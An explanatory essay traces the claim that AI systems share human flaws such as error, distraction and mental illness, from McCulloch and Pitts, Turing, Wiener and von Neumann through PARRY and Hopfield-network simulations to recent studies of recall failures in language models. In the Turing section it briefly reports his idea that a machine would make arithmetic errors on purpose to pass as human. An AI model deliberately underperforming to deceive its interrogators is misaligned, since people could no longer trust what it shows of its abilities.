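# Whether AI systems share the flaws of human minds: error, distraction and mental illness

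## What the claim is and what brains and neural networks have in common

Artificial neural networks are computer programs made up of many simple connected units, inspired by the nerve cells of the brain. Chatbots, image recognisers and most other systems now called artificial intelligence (AI) run on them. Since the first computers, people have used what they know about brains to draw conclusions about machines. One such argument is that if an AI is a neural network like a brain, it will get distracted, make mistakes, perhaps fall mentally ill, and need years of teaching before it is much use.

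The neuroscientist Zachary Mainen put forward a modern version of the claim in 2018. Researchers already study AI algorithms to learn about patients with depression or hallucinations, and in Vice's *If AI Thinks Like a Human It May Get Depressed*, Mainen asked why an AI would be immune to the same problems. The argument was based on serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. Mainen held that serotonin signals surprise more than happiness and helps the brain drop outdated beliefs, so depression may partly be a failure to adapt to change. Mainen conceded, in remarks quoted by The Next Web (2018), that serotonin could be a mere "biological quirk". But if it solves a problem that any intelligent system faces, a machine might need an equivalent, which could also go wrong.

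### Three reasons for expecting shared flaws

That "if" matters. The everyday claim runs together three reasons for expecting human flaws in machines, and they predict different things.

One argument for shared flaws is that neural networks are built like brains and so should fail in similar ways. The resemblance goes back to a 1943 paper in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as a logic device that is either on or off. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces today's networks to that paper, but quotes the historian Matthew Cobb, who calls the original framework "complete rubbish" as a description of real nervous systems. If structure causes the flaws, any neural network should show humanlike flaws, whatever it learned from, and an ordinary accounting program should not.

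Mainen's argument rests instead on shared problems. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, attributes much of what is distinctive about human thought to limited time, computation and communication. A learner that cannot consider everything must take shortcuts, and those shortcuts fail in predictable situations. This reasoning applies to any learner with similar limits, with or without neurons, but the limits of brains and AI systems often differ. The brain's limited energy supply restricts working memory, as *Less is More* (2025) points out, whereas language models use heavy computing resources and weeks of training. Engineers can also copy everything one program has learned into another, which no teacher can do with a pupil.

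The programs behind chatbots also learn mostly from text written by people, which contains their errors, moods and excuses. A program that has learned to continue such writing may reproduce a flaw without any of the conditions that caused it in people. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible example. People more readily call an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, and language models have the same bias. The models may have picked it up from text, or it may be a shortcut that many reasoners would take, and the bias looks the same in either case.

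### How a neural network works

Each unit in a network receives numbers, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of the connection it arrived through), adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. In symbols, the output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the constant and f the function. The output becomes an input to units in the next layer. Almost everything the network has learned is stored in the weights.

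Psychiatric Times' *The Human Brain vs the Chatbot Brain* (2026) outlines how training sets a network's weights by error correction. The network processes an example, and a formula measures how far its output is from the right answer. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers, calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Repeated over an enormous number of examples, these adjustments make an initially useless network capable.

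For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The finished model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The model's context is all the input it has at that moment, including the user's question and its own reply so far. A new conversation starts with a new context and the same weights, so the model keeps nothing from earlier conversations unless other software saves it and adds it to the new context. After the first round of training, developers usually train the model further, on examples of good answers or by rewarding outputs that score well. This changes the weights again and turns a text predictor into a system that converses or carries out tasks.

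### What a brain has that a network lacks

Brains also learn by changing the strength of connections, but Stone (2024), in *AI versus the human brain*, holds that the similarity ends there. A brain has some 86 billion neurons, each with about 7,000 synapses, the junctions through which it receives signals from other cells. A neuron's output depends on the signals it received in the recent past, while a typical artificial unit's output depends only on its present inputs. According to Quanta Magazine, matching the complexity of one biological neuron takes a network of five to eight layers. Backpropagation did not come directly from neuroscience, and Granger argues in *The encroachment of artificial intelligence* that the brain's pathways do not carry the kind of error signal it requires. These differences weaken the argument from shared structure but do not affect the other two reasons.

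The differences between brains and neural networks matter most for the causes of failure. Human performance depends on chemistry and on a body. Neuromodulators, slow-acting chemicals that spread across whole regions of the brain, change how it responds over seconds to minutes. The hormone cortisol readies the body for action under stress, and sleep consolidates memories. A language model has no counterpart to any of these, and it has no tissue that ages. Its weights stay the same however many replies it writes, so it does not tire. Its answers may get worse during a long task as its context grows, but that is a different cause from fatigue. If it writes that it is exhausted, the first explanation to consider is that it learned to do so from human text.

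A brain also keeps learning as it works, whereas a model is normally trained in a separate phase, so a chatbot does not gain experience from its work. When a conversation ends, as Stone observes, the model's activity stops, so it cannot brood afterwards.

Engineers could close some of these gaps. Srikanth Ramaswamy's group at Newcastle University has proposed giving networks information like that supplied by neuromodulators, in the hope that the networks would learn continuously. Such networks would have the equivalent of neuromodulation that Mainen's argument depends on.

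### Slips, mistakes, distraction and disorder

"Making mistakes" covers several kinds of failure. The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, sorts them by intention. In a slip, someone intends the right action but carries it out wrongly, as when a physician means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams and writes 5. If the cause is a failure of memory, as when a nurse forgets a dose and gives it late, Reason calls it a lapse. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the plan itself is wrong, as when the physician calculates the dose with the wrong formula. Alan Turing made a somewhat different distinction in 1950, between machines that malfunction and machines that reach false conclusions.

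Reason's division is hard to apply to a machine because somebody has to say what the machine was trying to do. If a model writes out a plan and then departs from it, that looks like a slip. A single wrong answer may give no clue whether the error was in the plan or in carrying it out.

Distraction is a common route to a slip. Reason's own best-known case, which Darby (2014), in *Error Messages*, retells, began with a pot of tea and a howling cat. The cat captured Reason's attention just as the tea was due to go in, and a spoonful of cat food went into the teapot. Attention is a limited resource. When a noise or a worry takes most of it, a habit can run on unsupervised, and by Reason's estimate about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips consist of a well-practised routine intruding where it does not belong. (The "attention" inside a language model is a calculation that weighs one part of the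 context against another, and shares little with this beyond the name.)

Reason generalises from such cases that when attention or knowledge runs short, the mind falls back on whatever response is frequent, familiar and suited to the setting. Language models also tend to favour frequent responses. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, by now an old model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in writing. Reason attributes the human tendency to a shortage of attention or information, whereas Ku and colleagues attribute the model's to its having learned to predict likely text.

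Mental disorder requires more than odd behaviour. The philosopher Jerome Wakefield defines it as harmful dysfunction. On this view, which Jurjako (2024) sets out in *Are mental dysfunctions autonomous from brain dysfunctions?*, a condition is a disorder if it harms the person and the harm comes from a bodily or psychological mechanism failing to do the job natural selection shaped it for. *What are Mental Disorders?* describes the harm as considerable suffering or distress, but we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a machine feels anything. Natural selection also gave language models no functions, and the closest substitute is whatever their training and designers fitted them to do. By that standard, a model that continues a despairing story in despairing words is functioning properly.

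Wakefield thinks a mind can malfunction even when the brain works perfectly. In Wakefield's example, a gosling sees a fox on hatching, takes it for its mother, follows it and dies, although every nerve cell worked properly. Jurjako relays two objections. The first is that the gosling's mechanism may have been sound and its environment bad, just as a person's lungs can be sound when the person cannot breathe in space. The second, from Harriet Fagerberg, is that the comparison with faulty software on good hardware fails because evolution never designed the mind separately from the brain. Fagerberg's objection does not apply to computers. People design chips and networks separately, so a network can malfunction on hardware that works perfectly. The first objection applies well to AI, since a chatbot that starts behaving strangely after hours of strange input may be working properly in a bad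 environment.

### Three levels of resemblance

A machine's flaw can resemble a human one at three levels. At the level of behaviour, machines and people fail in the same situations and in the same way. At the level of cause, the same kind of condition leads to the failure, such as a shortage of time or two memories that interfere. At the level of computation, the failure also happens through the same internal steps. These levels are related to the three that the neuroscientist David Marr used to analyse any information-processing system: the problem the system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical mechanism that carries out the procedure. Ku and colleagues apply Marr's levels to language models. A match at one level does not guarantee a match at the next. In the debate that *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) takes up, several linguists, including Resnik, argue that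 a model that matches people's behaviour with language may still process it quite differently.

Failing to recall a name shows how the levels can differ. A person starts to introduce an old acquaintance and cannot recall the name. It is still in memory, since the speaker would recognize it at once on hearing it, can often give the first letter, and may feel it on the tip of the tongue.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, found something like this in language models, using dictionary words instead of people's names. When they gave one model a definition of "unilateralism", it answered "isolationism" all 21 times, yet it picked the right word from four options in every order they tried. The model produced the word in all 20 attempts when told that it began with u, but never without the letter or with a wrong one. That case was unusually clear. Across six models and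 all the English words the models had persistently failed to name, retrying succeeded 11 per cent of the time without a hint and 62 per cent with the first letter. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found a similar effect for names and other facts. Supplying the first token of the answer to factual questions corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors of 16 models. However, a token can be a whole word, so it gives away more than a letter does.

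The models' behaviour therefore largely matches that of people, but it differs in awareness of the failure. A person in this state hesitates and says that the word is nearly there. The models gave a wrong word fluently, and when Xia and colleagues let them report a tip-of-the-tongue state, they were no more likely to do so for words they could recognise than for words they could not.

The causes are only broadly similar. In a leading account of the human case, summarised by Sok and colleagues, the cause is a weak connection between a word's meaning and its sound. In models, too, the trouble often lies in access rather than storage. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) estimates that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts in the test but could not reliably recall 25 to 33 per cent without first reasoning in writing. Its evidence suggests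 that access fails when a question presents a fact differently from how the model met it in training. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band that first played at that club. Nobody has shown that this is the same fault as the human one. Xia and colleagues cannot rule out that the first letter narrows the model's search to any word that fits, as in a crossword, rather than helping it retrieve a word it already had.

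The likeness does not extend to the underlying computation. In the standard theory of speech, a person prepares a concept, selects a word and then assembles its sound, and a tip-of-the-tongue state is a breakdown late in that sequence. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) notes in *Before the Word* that a language model has no separate stage for the form of a word, and the analogy covers only the pattern of successes and failures. The model must output a token at every step. Sok and colleagues found that its uncertainty was highest at the first token of the answer, and after a wrong start, the rest of the answer tends to follow from it.

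The difference affects how people and models recover from the failure. Reason found that people recover the missing word in three ways, each about equally often. They search for it deliberately, they come across it somewhere, or it comes to them while they are doing something else. Reasoning step by step helps a model much as a deliberate search helps a person, and giving it the first letter helps much as a chance reminder does. But nothing is running in the model between conversations, so the word can't come to it then.

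## 1943 to 1979: early computing and the prediction that machines would err and break down

*A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) describes a nerve cell that is either on or off. The cell fires when enough of its incoming connections are active at nearly the same time, but a single active inhibitory connection stops it. Its firing therefore amounts to a statement that is true or false, such as "the cold receptor was active a moment ago". A net of cells combines such statements with "and", "or" and "not".

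McCulloch and Pitts's worked example is a small net that produces a false sensation even though every cell works correctly. It reproduces an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin only for a moment, but cold if it stays there. The "heat" cell fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. The "cold" cell fires only if the cold receptor fired in both of the last two steps. A brief chill therefore makes the heat cell fire but not the cold cell.

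McCulloch was mainly a neurophysiologist and psychiatrist (Piccinini 2004), and his paper with Pitts ends with psychiatry. If the net changes, they wrote, "hallucinations, delusions, confusions and disorientation intervene". They expected neurophysiology to explain "diseased mentality" completely. This is an early form of the argument from shared structure, which holds that if a mind is a net, a disordered mind is an altered one. But they also saw that different nets can produce the same behaviour, so nobody can infer the net from a patient's behaviour. They noted that organic disease is hard to tell from hysteria, and either from pretence.

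### Two kinds of error

By 1950 a few digital computers were running, and sceptics were naming things that no machine would ever do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing listed some of them, including being kind, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and making mistakes.

Turing found the complaint about mistakes "a curious one". It could be read as a claim about the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The interrogator could identify the machine by setting a few sums and seeing which player answered accurately. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would make errors on purpose. In one of the paper's sample dialogues, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low.

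Errors of that sort are deliberate. Turing divided real errors into errors of functioning and errors of conclusion. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. Philosophers like to discuss abstract machines, which have no such faults by definition, and only in that sense can machines never make mistakes. An error of conclusion occurs when a machine produces a false statement, which can happen even when every part works. It also requires someone to attach a meaning to the output, so a machine that repeatedly types "0 = 1" is wrong only if those marks stand for arithmetic.

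Turing's more realistic example was a machine that reasons by induction, generalising from the cases it has met to those it has not. This method must sometimes go wrong, because the next case may break a rule that fitted all the earlier ones. Most English children, Turing remarked, decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. They make this mistake because they have seen too little of the world, not because anything is wrong with their brains. Griffiths's argument from limited resources, seventy years later, has the same form and applies to any learner with limited experience. Machines and people may still make different mistakes, depending on what each has met and how each generalises.

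### The child machine

Turing wanted a machine that could learn partly because programming was slow. A machine might need up to a billion binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well. At Turing's own rate of a thousand digits a day, about sixty people would need fifty years to write the program, even if they discarded none of their work.

Turing's quicker method was to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. This process would resemble evolution, but the experimenter's judgment would speed it up. As a first approximation, Turing expected that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

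Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments. The machine would become less likely to repeat whatever it did shortly before a punishment signal, and more likely to repeat whatever it did before a reward. Turing pointed out that this does not assume that the machine has feelings. Teaching this way is also slow, because the pupil can receive no more information than the number of signals allows. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guesswork, with a blow for each wrong guess, "would probably feel very sore indeed". The teacher would therefore also need a language for orders and facts. Turing had already taught one small child machine a few things, but his method was too unorthodox for this to count as a success.

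Turing expected two results that bear on error. The teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside the pupil. And no learned process would be certain to give the right result, since if it were, the machine could never unlearn it. On this view fallibility comes with the ability to learn, and more schooling does not remove it. (Developers now train language models partly by reward, although the rest of their education has looked little like a child's.)

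### Wiener on worry and overload

A machine that makes mistakes is not necessarily capable of mental illness. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already brought mental illness into the comparison two years before Turing's paper. Wiener (1948) began *Cybernetics and Psychopathology* by saying that he was neither a psychopathologist nor a psychiatrist, and that he did not claim that any particular illness came from a particular defect in the brain as a computing machine. He warned that readers who drew such conclusions did so at their own risk. Wiener used the faults of machines to think about patients, while most later versions of the claim reason in the opposite direction.

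Doctors expected every mental disorder to leave some mark on the brain, and disorders caused by injuries, tumours and clots did. But nobody could identify at autopsy the brain of someone who had had schizophrenia, manic depression or paranoia, and doctors called these disorders "functional". Wiener answered that a working computer includes its instructions and the information it has stored since it started, as well as its hardware, and that an adult brain is similar. Some of the information circulates as activity, which stops when the machine is switched off or the brain dies. The rest depends on how readily each synapse passes a signal, which no one could measure in a corpse. Wiener therefore found it unsurprising to regard the functional disorders as "fundamentally diseases of memory".

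Worry was Wiener's main example. McCulloch and Pitts had shown that activity can go round a closed loop of neurons indefinitely. Wiener thought such a loop could hardly stay stable for long in a large nervous system. Usually the activity dies away. Otherwise it spreads to more and more neurons until it occupies far too many, which may be what happens in an anxiety neurosis. The patient no longer has enough free neurons for ordinary thought. As ordinary thought declines, the remaining neurons are less busy, so the worry spreads to them more easily. Eventually it also alters long-term memory and becomes harder to treat.

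Machines had comparable accidents. A gear tooth could slip to where no other tooth could pull it back, and an electronic computer could enter a cycle that nobody knew how to stop. Wiener wrote that engineers first cleared the machine of all its information and started again with different data. If that failed, they shook it or sent an abnormally large electrical pulse through it. As a last resort, they disconnected the faulty part and hoped the rest would be enough.

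Wiener's human counterparts to these remedies were sleep, shock treatment and lobotomy, an operation that removes or isolates part of the frontal lobes. The parallel is loose because, as Wiener explained, only death clears a brain completely, and nobody can start it again afterward. Sleep clears it partly, but a bad enough worry prevents sleep. Shock treatment may break the cycle, but it does some damage to memory. Lobotomy works by damaging the patient's capacity to go on worrying, which Wiener equated with conscience. Wiener suspected that lobotomy was popular partly because it made patients easier to look after.

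The machine faults match only part of the theory. A computer caught in a cycle repeats the same steps, and a slipped gear stays slipped. Neither fault spreads to neighbouring parts, as worry does in the theory. Wiener also had no measurements showing that neurons behave this way in anxious patients.

For overload there was at least a calculation. A telephone call, in Wiener's example, passes through n switching stages, which fail independently and equally often. If each stage works with probability q, the call gets through with probability p = qⁿ, so each stage needs

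q = p^(1/n).

For 75 per cent of calls to get through five stages, each stage must work 0.75^(1/5) = 0.944 of the time, or about 94 per cent (Wiener printed 95). For 90 per cent of calls to get through, each stage must work 98 per cent of the time. At 87 per cent per stage, half the calls fail, and subscribers start asking the company to remove their telephones. Each stage must be more reliable when there are more of them. With fifty stages that each work 98 per cent of the time, only 36 per cent of calls get through.

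Wiener concluded that a system with many stages may show no obvious trouble until traffic reaches a critical point, and then suddenly fail. Human thought probably uses the longest chains of neurons of any animal's, so it would operate close to that point. Too much traffic, the loss of channels through injury, or channels already occupied by worry could overload it and cause a sudden breakdown "very possibly amounting to insanity". Size adds to the risk, because a brain that doubles in length, breadth and height has eight times as many cell bodies but only four times as many long-distance fibres, so each fibre must carry twice the traffic. Wiener inferred that mental disorder is most conspicuous, and probably most common, in people partly because the human brain is superior. By the same reasoning, a more capable machine would be more fragile if it also relied on longer chains and crowded connections.

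The calculation shows a steep but smooth decline, so it does not establish a sudden jam. A sudden jam requires each stage to fail more often as traffic rises, an effect Wiener described but did not calculate. Researchers later produced abrupt collapses in simulated networks by overloading them with memories. The calculation also assumes that nothing corrects errors as they pass through the chain.

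### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers were already correcting computer errors. Wiener described computers that ran each operation on two or three mechanisms. A computer with two stopped and signalled to the operator if they disagreed, while one with three accepted the majority's answer and carried on. He thought the brain probably did something similar, since it was unlikely to rely on a single neuron for an important message.

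In lectures from 1952, printed in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann examined how far such methods could go. He treated error as "an essential part of the process" and assumed that every component, whether neuron or vacuum tube, had a small fixed probability ε of failing at each operation, independently of the other components.

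If these failures are not corrected, the output gradually becomes unrelated to the input. Suppose a loop stores one signal by continuing to fire, and each step has a probability ε of error. If the signal is correct at the start, the probability that it is still correct after s steps is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s. When ε is 1 per cent, this falls to 57 per cent after a hundred steps and keeps falling towards 50 per cent. Stored information decays, as Gács (1986) later put it, and something must actively maintain it.

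Suppose instead that three copies of a machine feed a component that takes a majority vote. If each copy errs independently with probability η, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, so an error rate of 10 per cent falls to 2.8 per cent. If the voting component itself errs with probability ε, the final error rate is ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). Von Neumann showed that repeated voting can hold errors down only if ε is below one sixth, and that above this the error rate approaches one half.

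With everything tripled at each step, a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components, more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe. Von Neumann therefore proposed sending each message along a bundle of lines, with extra components to restore the signal at intervals. The message would be "yes" if at least 93 per cent of the lines were active and "no" if at most 7 per cent were, and anything in between would count as a malfunction. With components that failed once in 200 operations, a computer of 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000-fold copying to run for eight hours between errors. A brain that made one serious error in 10,000 years would need 20,000- to 30,000-fold copying. Copying on this scale was impractical with the technology of the 1950s, but not obviously so with nerve cells.

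Von Neumann doubted that brains work this way. Nerves are bundles of fibres, but they seem to convey quantities by how often they fire, they mix electrical signals with chemical ones, and they reach results in far fewer steps than a computer. McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the theory because it required better neurons than real brains were likely to have. According to *The Stability of Biological Systems*, von Neumann also used to ask how a person could drink three glasses of whiskey, enough to shift the thresholds of the neurons, and still think, speak and walk. Voting cannot explain this, because it protects against independent failures and whiskey affects all the neurons together.

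For the same reason, copying does not correct Turing's errors of conclusion. Three copies of a program that has learned a false rule will all give the same wrong answer. Feedback can also preserve an error. Von Neumann warned of a machine that "remembers its mistakes, so to speak", because a single misfire in a memory loop changes everything the loop does afterwards until another misfire reverses it.

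### PARRY, a program that passed as paranoid

In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues at Stanford University deliberately gave a computer program symptoms of paranoia. The program, PARRY, played a paranoid hospital patient in typed interviews. It followed hand-written rules and was not a neural network, and it learned nothing. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) explained how the rules worked.

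PARRY compared each sentence from the interviewer with stored patterns and classified it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. Malevolent sentences included insults and threats of confinement or attack. A question about the patient's sex life counted as an implied insult, and a question about whether the Mafia knew the patient's whereabouts counted as a threat. The program represented fear, anger and mistrust as three numbers. An insult raised anger, a physical threat raised fear, and mistrust rose with both. Benevolent or neutral sentences lowered all three. The program then chose a ready-made reply from a list, according to the topic and the three numbers. When anger was high and the other two were moderate, for instance, it chose a hostile counter-attack. A strong version had delusions about the Mafia, and a weak version was merely suspicious.

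Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient by teletype, without knowing that one might be a program. Only three patients took part, one of them six times. Colby (1974), in *Validation*, adds that an assistant watched the psychiatrists' messages to PARRY and retyped any with spelling mistakes, which the program could not handle. The eight interviewers and 33 other psychiatrists, who read transcripts, rated how paranoid each interviewee seemed. PARRY scored as more paranoid than the patient in 15 of the 35 comparisons that did not end in a tie. The strong version of PARRY scored above the patients and the weak version below them, as Colby had intended.

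Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 more psychiatrists and told them that one interviewee was a computer. Of the 41 who replied, 21 identified it correctly, as did 32 of 67 computer scientists. Both results are close to chance, although with so few psychiatrists their true rate could have been anywhere from 36 to 66 per cent. Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if expert judges could question it themselves.

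As a control, Colby's group made a version called RANDOM-PARRY, which chose at random from the same stock of replies, whatever the interviewer had said. Colby reports that 69 psychiatrists compared its transcripts with a patient's and 34 identified the program, which is again no better than chance. He concluded that the test was weak.

The psychiatrists' comments suggest why. Evasive or irrelevant answers can pass for symptoms of paranoia, which makes it a convenient condition to simulate. When the strong version answered a question about avoiding the underworld with a remark about the power of gangsters, one interviewer recognised a non sequitur but thought the patient might have become too defensive to reply directly.

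Psychiatrists did find differences between the program and the patients when asked more detailed questions. Colby and Hilf (1973), in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, had them score the replies on twelve features. On average, they rated PARRY angrier than the patients (2.96 against 2.03), as well as more mistrustful, more bizarre and worse at understanding language. They rated the patients' delusions as stronger (3.06 against 1.51 for PARRY).

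Even a perfect match would not have shown that PARRY had a disorder. Colby and Hilf offered its rules as a theoretical explanation of paranoid processes, and the ratings of the weak and strong versions gave the rules some support. But RANDOM-PARRY could pass as a patient without using those rules to choose its replies, an ambiguity that McCulloch and Pitts had described thirty years earlier. PARRY scanned for malice first because its programmers had designed it to, so it had no dysfunction by Wakefield's definition, and nobody had reason to think that a number labelled "fear" caused it any distress. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whose 1949 lecture Turing quotes, had called the artificial signalling of a feeling "an easy contrivance". PARRY also started every interview in the same state, so it could not get worse or better from one to the next.

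## 1980 to 2011: small neural networks that failed like patients

PARRY's programmers wrote its symptoms by hand. From the 1980s, researchers could instead build a small neural network that did an ordinary task, such as recalling a pattern or reading a word, then overload or damage it and count the errors. Nobody had scripted those errors, so a resemblance to patients was stronger evidence than PARRY's interviews were.

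### Hopfield's memory network

Many of these studies used a memory that the physicist John Hopfield built from on-or-off units like those of McCulloch and Pitts. An ordinary computer finds a stored item by its address. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) wanted a network that could find the item from part of its content, as a reader might recall a whole reference from one author's name and the year.

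In the simplest version, every unit connects to every other and has a state s of +1 or −1. Storing a memory raises the weight between two units that have the same state in it and lowers the weight between two that differ. If aᵢ is the state of unit i in memory A, bᵢ its state in memory B, and so on, the weight between units i and j is

Tᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ + bᵢbⱼ + …

To recall a memory, the user sets the units to an incomplete or damaged version of it and lets them update one at a time, in random order. A unit becomes +1 if its input, the weighted sum of the other units' states, is positive, and −1 if it is negative.

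The updating always comes to an end. Hopfield showed this with a quantity called the energy,

E = −½ Σ Tᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of different units, counted in both directions. Every time a unit changes state, E falls. It cannot fall forever, so the network must reach a state that no unit will leave. Such a state is an attractor, and the starting states that lead to it form its basin of attraction. The usual picture is a ball that rolls to the bottom of whichever valley it starts in.

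Eight units are enough to show both recall and its characteristic failure. Take three memories:

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory A | + | + | + | + | + | + | − | − |
| Memory B | + | + | + | + | − | − | + | + |
| Memory C | + | + | − | − | + | + | + | + |

Suppose the network stores only A, and unit 8 starts at + by mistake. The other seven units all push it towards −, so its input is −7 and it switches to −, which completes the network's recall of A.

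Now suppose the network stores all three. Each memory is still stable, but so is a state that nobody stored, in which all eight units are +. In that state, unit 3, for example, stays at +. Its weight is 3 to unit 4, because the two agree in every memory, 1 to units 1 and 2, and −1 to units 5 to 8, so its input is 3 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 1. The other units stay at + too. This false memory is a majority vote of A, B and C. Its energy is −12, against −20 for each true memory, so its valley is shallower, but the network can still fall into it. Start again from A with unit 8 wrong. If unit 8 updates before unit 7, unit 8's input is −5 and the network recovers A. If unit 7 updates first, unit 7's input is +1 and the network ends up in the false memory.

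In *'Unlearning' has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983) gave a verbal example. A network that has stored "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey" may recall "Walter, grey", because grey is equally similar to black and white. The association is plausible but does not follow from anything the network learned.

Each added memory makes recall less reliable. In a network of N units with n random memories, the memory being recalled contributes about N to each unit's input, always in the right direction. The contributions of the other memories are random and mostly cancel out, leaving noise of about √(nN). The signal is then √(N/n) times as large as the noise, so reliability depends on the number of memories per unit. Hopfield's simulated networks of 100 units almost always recalled five memories exactly. With 15 memories, about half were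 recalled with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest turned into something quite different.

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated that very large networks can store at most 0.138 memories per unit, or 138 memories for a thousand units. At this limit a recalled memory has only 1.5 per cent of its units wrong, but just beyond it the network can recall neither old memories nor new ones. Wiener had predicted this kind of sudden collapse from overload, although he was thinking of traffic, not storage.

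False memories also occur below the limit. Amit and colleagues found that blends of three memories are stable only below about 0.03 memories per unit. (The eight-unit example stores far more memories per unit than that, and works only because its three memories differ from one another in exactly half their units.) States that resemble no particular memory exist at every load, and above 0.051 memories per unit they have lower energy than the true memories. Above 0.138, they are almost the only stable states left.

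### Unlearning and dream sleep

Hopfield and colleagues reduced the false memories by running the storage rule backwards. They started the network in a random state, let it settle, and slightly weakened the state it reached. In the eight-unit example, fifteen such steps of size 0.01, applied to the all-plus state, are enough to remove this false memory. Each step lowers the input to unit 3 by 0.07, so fifteen steps take it from 1 to −0.05 and the all-plus state is no longer stable. The inputs that keep A, B and C stable never drop below 4.5.

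In a simulation with 32 units and five memories, unlearning made false memories rarer and the true ones more equally accessible. Before unlearning, the most accessible true memory was about three times as accessible as the least accessible one, and afterward it was 1.4 times as accessible. Too much unlearning destroyed the true memories as well.

In the same issue of *Nature*, Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and Graeme Mitchison proposed in *The function of dream sleep* (1983) that the brain does something similar every night. They expected an overloaded network to malfunction in ways they named after symptoms. It might produce bizarre associations ("fantasy"), settle into the same few states whatever the input ("obsession"), or respond to signals that should evoke nothing ("hallucination"). They thought a cortex that grows and learns would inevitably acquire such states.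 To get rid of them, it would have to cut itself off from the senses and muscles, stimulate itself at random, and weaken whatever states appeared.

Rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, seemed to fit. The muscles are relaxed, the cortex is very active, and the brain stem stimulates it in bursts. They wrote, "We dream in order to forget." After submitting their own work, they learned of Hopfield's, repeated the simulations and got the same results.

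The simulations show that unlearning can help an idealised network, but they are far from showing that sleep works this way. According to an article in Discover, the theory would be very hard to test and leaves open whether brains can unlearn at all. Later research on sleep has concentrated on the opposite process. *Sleep, Learning, and Dreams*, by Stickgold, Hobson and colleagues, reviews evidence that sleep strengthens many kinds of memory. Both ideas could be true, but evidence that sleep strengthens memories is not evidence that it also involves unlearning.

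If Crick and Mitchison were right, a machine with this kind of memory might need something like dreams. But Hopfield's 1982 paper had already described a simpler remedy, limiting each weight to between −3 and 3. The network then keeps its recent memories and gradually loses the old ones, without having to go offline.

### Simulated schizophrenia and mania

In *Computer simulations of neural information processing and the schizophrenia-mania dichotomy* (1987), the psychiatrist Ralph Hoffman took up the idea that an overloaded network resembles a disturbed mind. Hoffman disturbed simulated memory networks in two ways. Overloading them with memories produced misperceptions, loose associations and "parasitic" states that took over the flow of associations, which Hoffman compared to schizophrenia. When the units were made to behave more randomly, the network jumped from one pattern to another,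 which Hoffman compared to mania. In terms of valleys, overload changes the landscape, while randomness keeps knocking the ball out of the valley it has reached.

Overload does not explain why schizophrenia usually begins in late adolescence or early adulthood. Hoffman and Dobscha (1989), in *Cortical Pruning and the Development of Schizophrenia*, suggested that the pruning of synapses, a normal part of brain development, might go on too long in people with the illness. The density of synapses in one layer of the prefrontal cortex peaks between the ages of five and seven, then falls by 30 to 40 per cent by about 16, apparently because nerve fibres lose branches and not because cells die. In line with this suggestion, many brain scans, though not all, had shown reduced activity in the frontal lobes of people with schizophrenia.

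Hoffman and Dobscha tested this by removing connections from Hopfield networks. Excessive pruning disturbed the networks in ways that they thought could cause hallucinations and delusions in a person. That is a large inference, because a Hopfield network settles into patterns of pluses and minuses, and the experimenters decided which patterns corresponded to a delusion.

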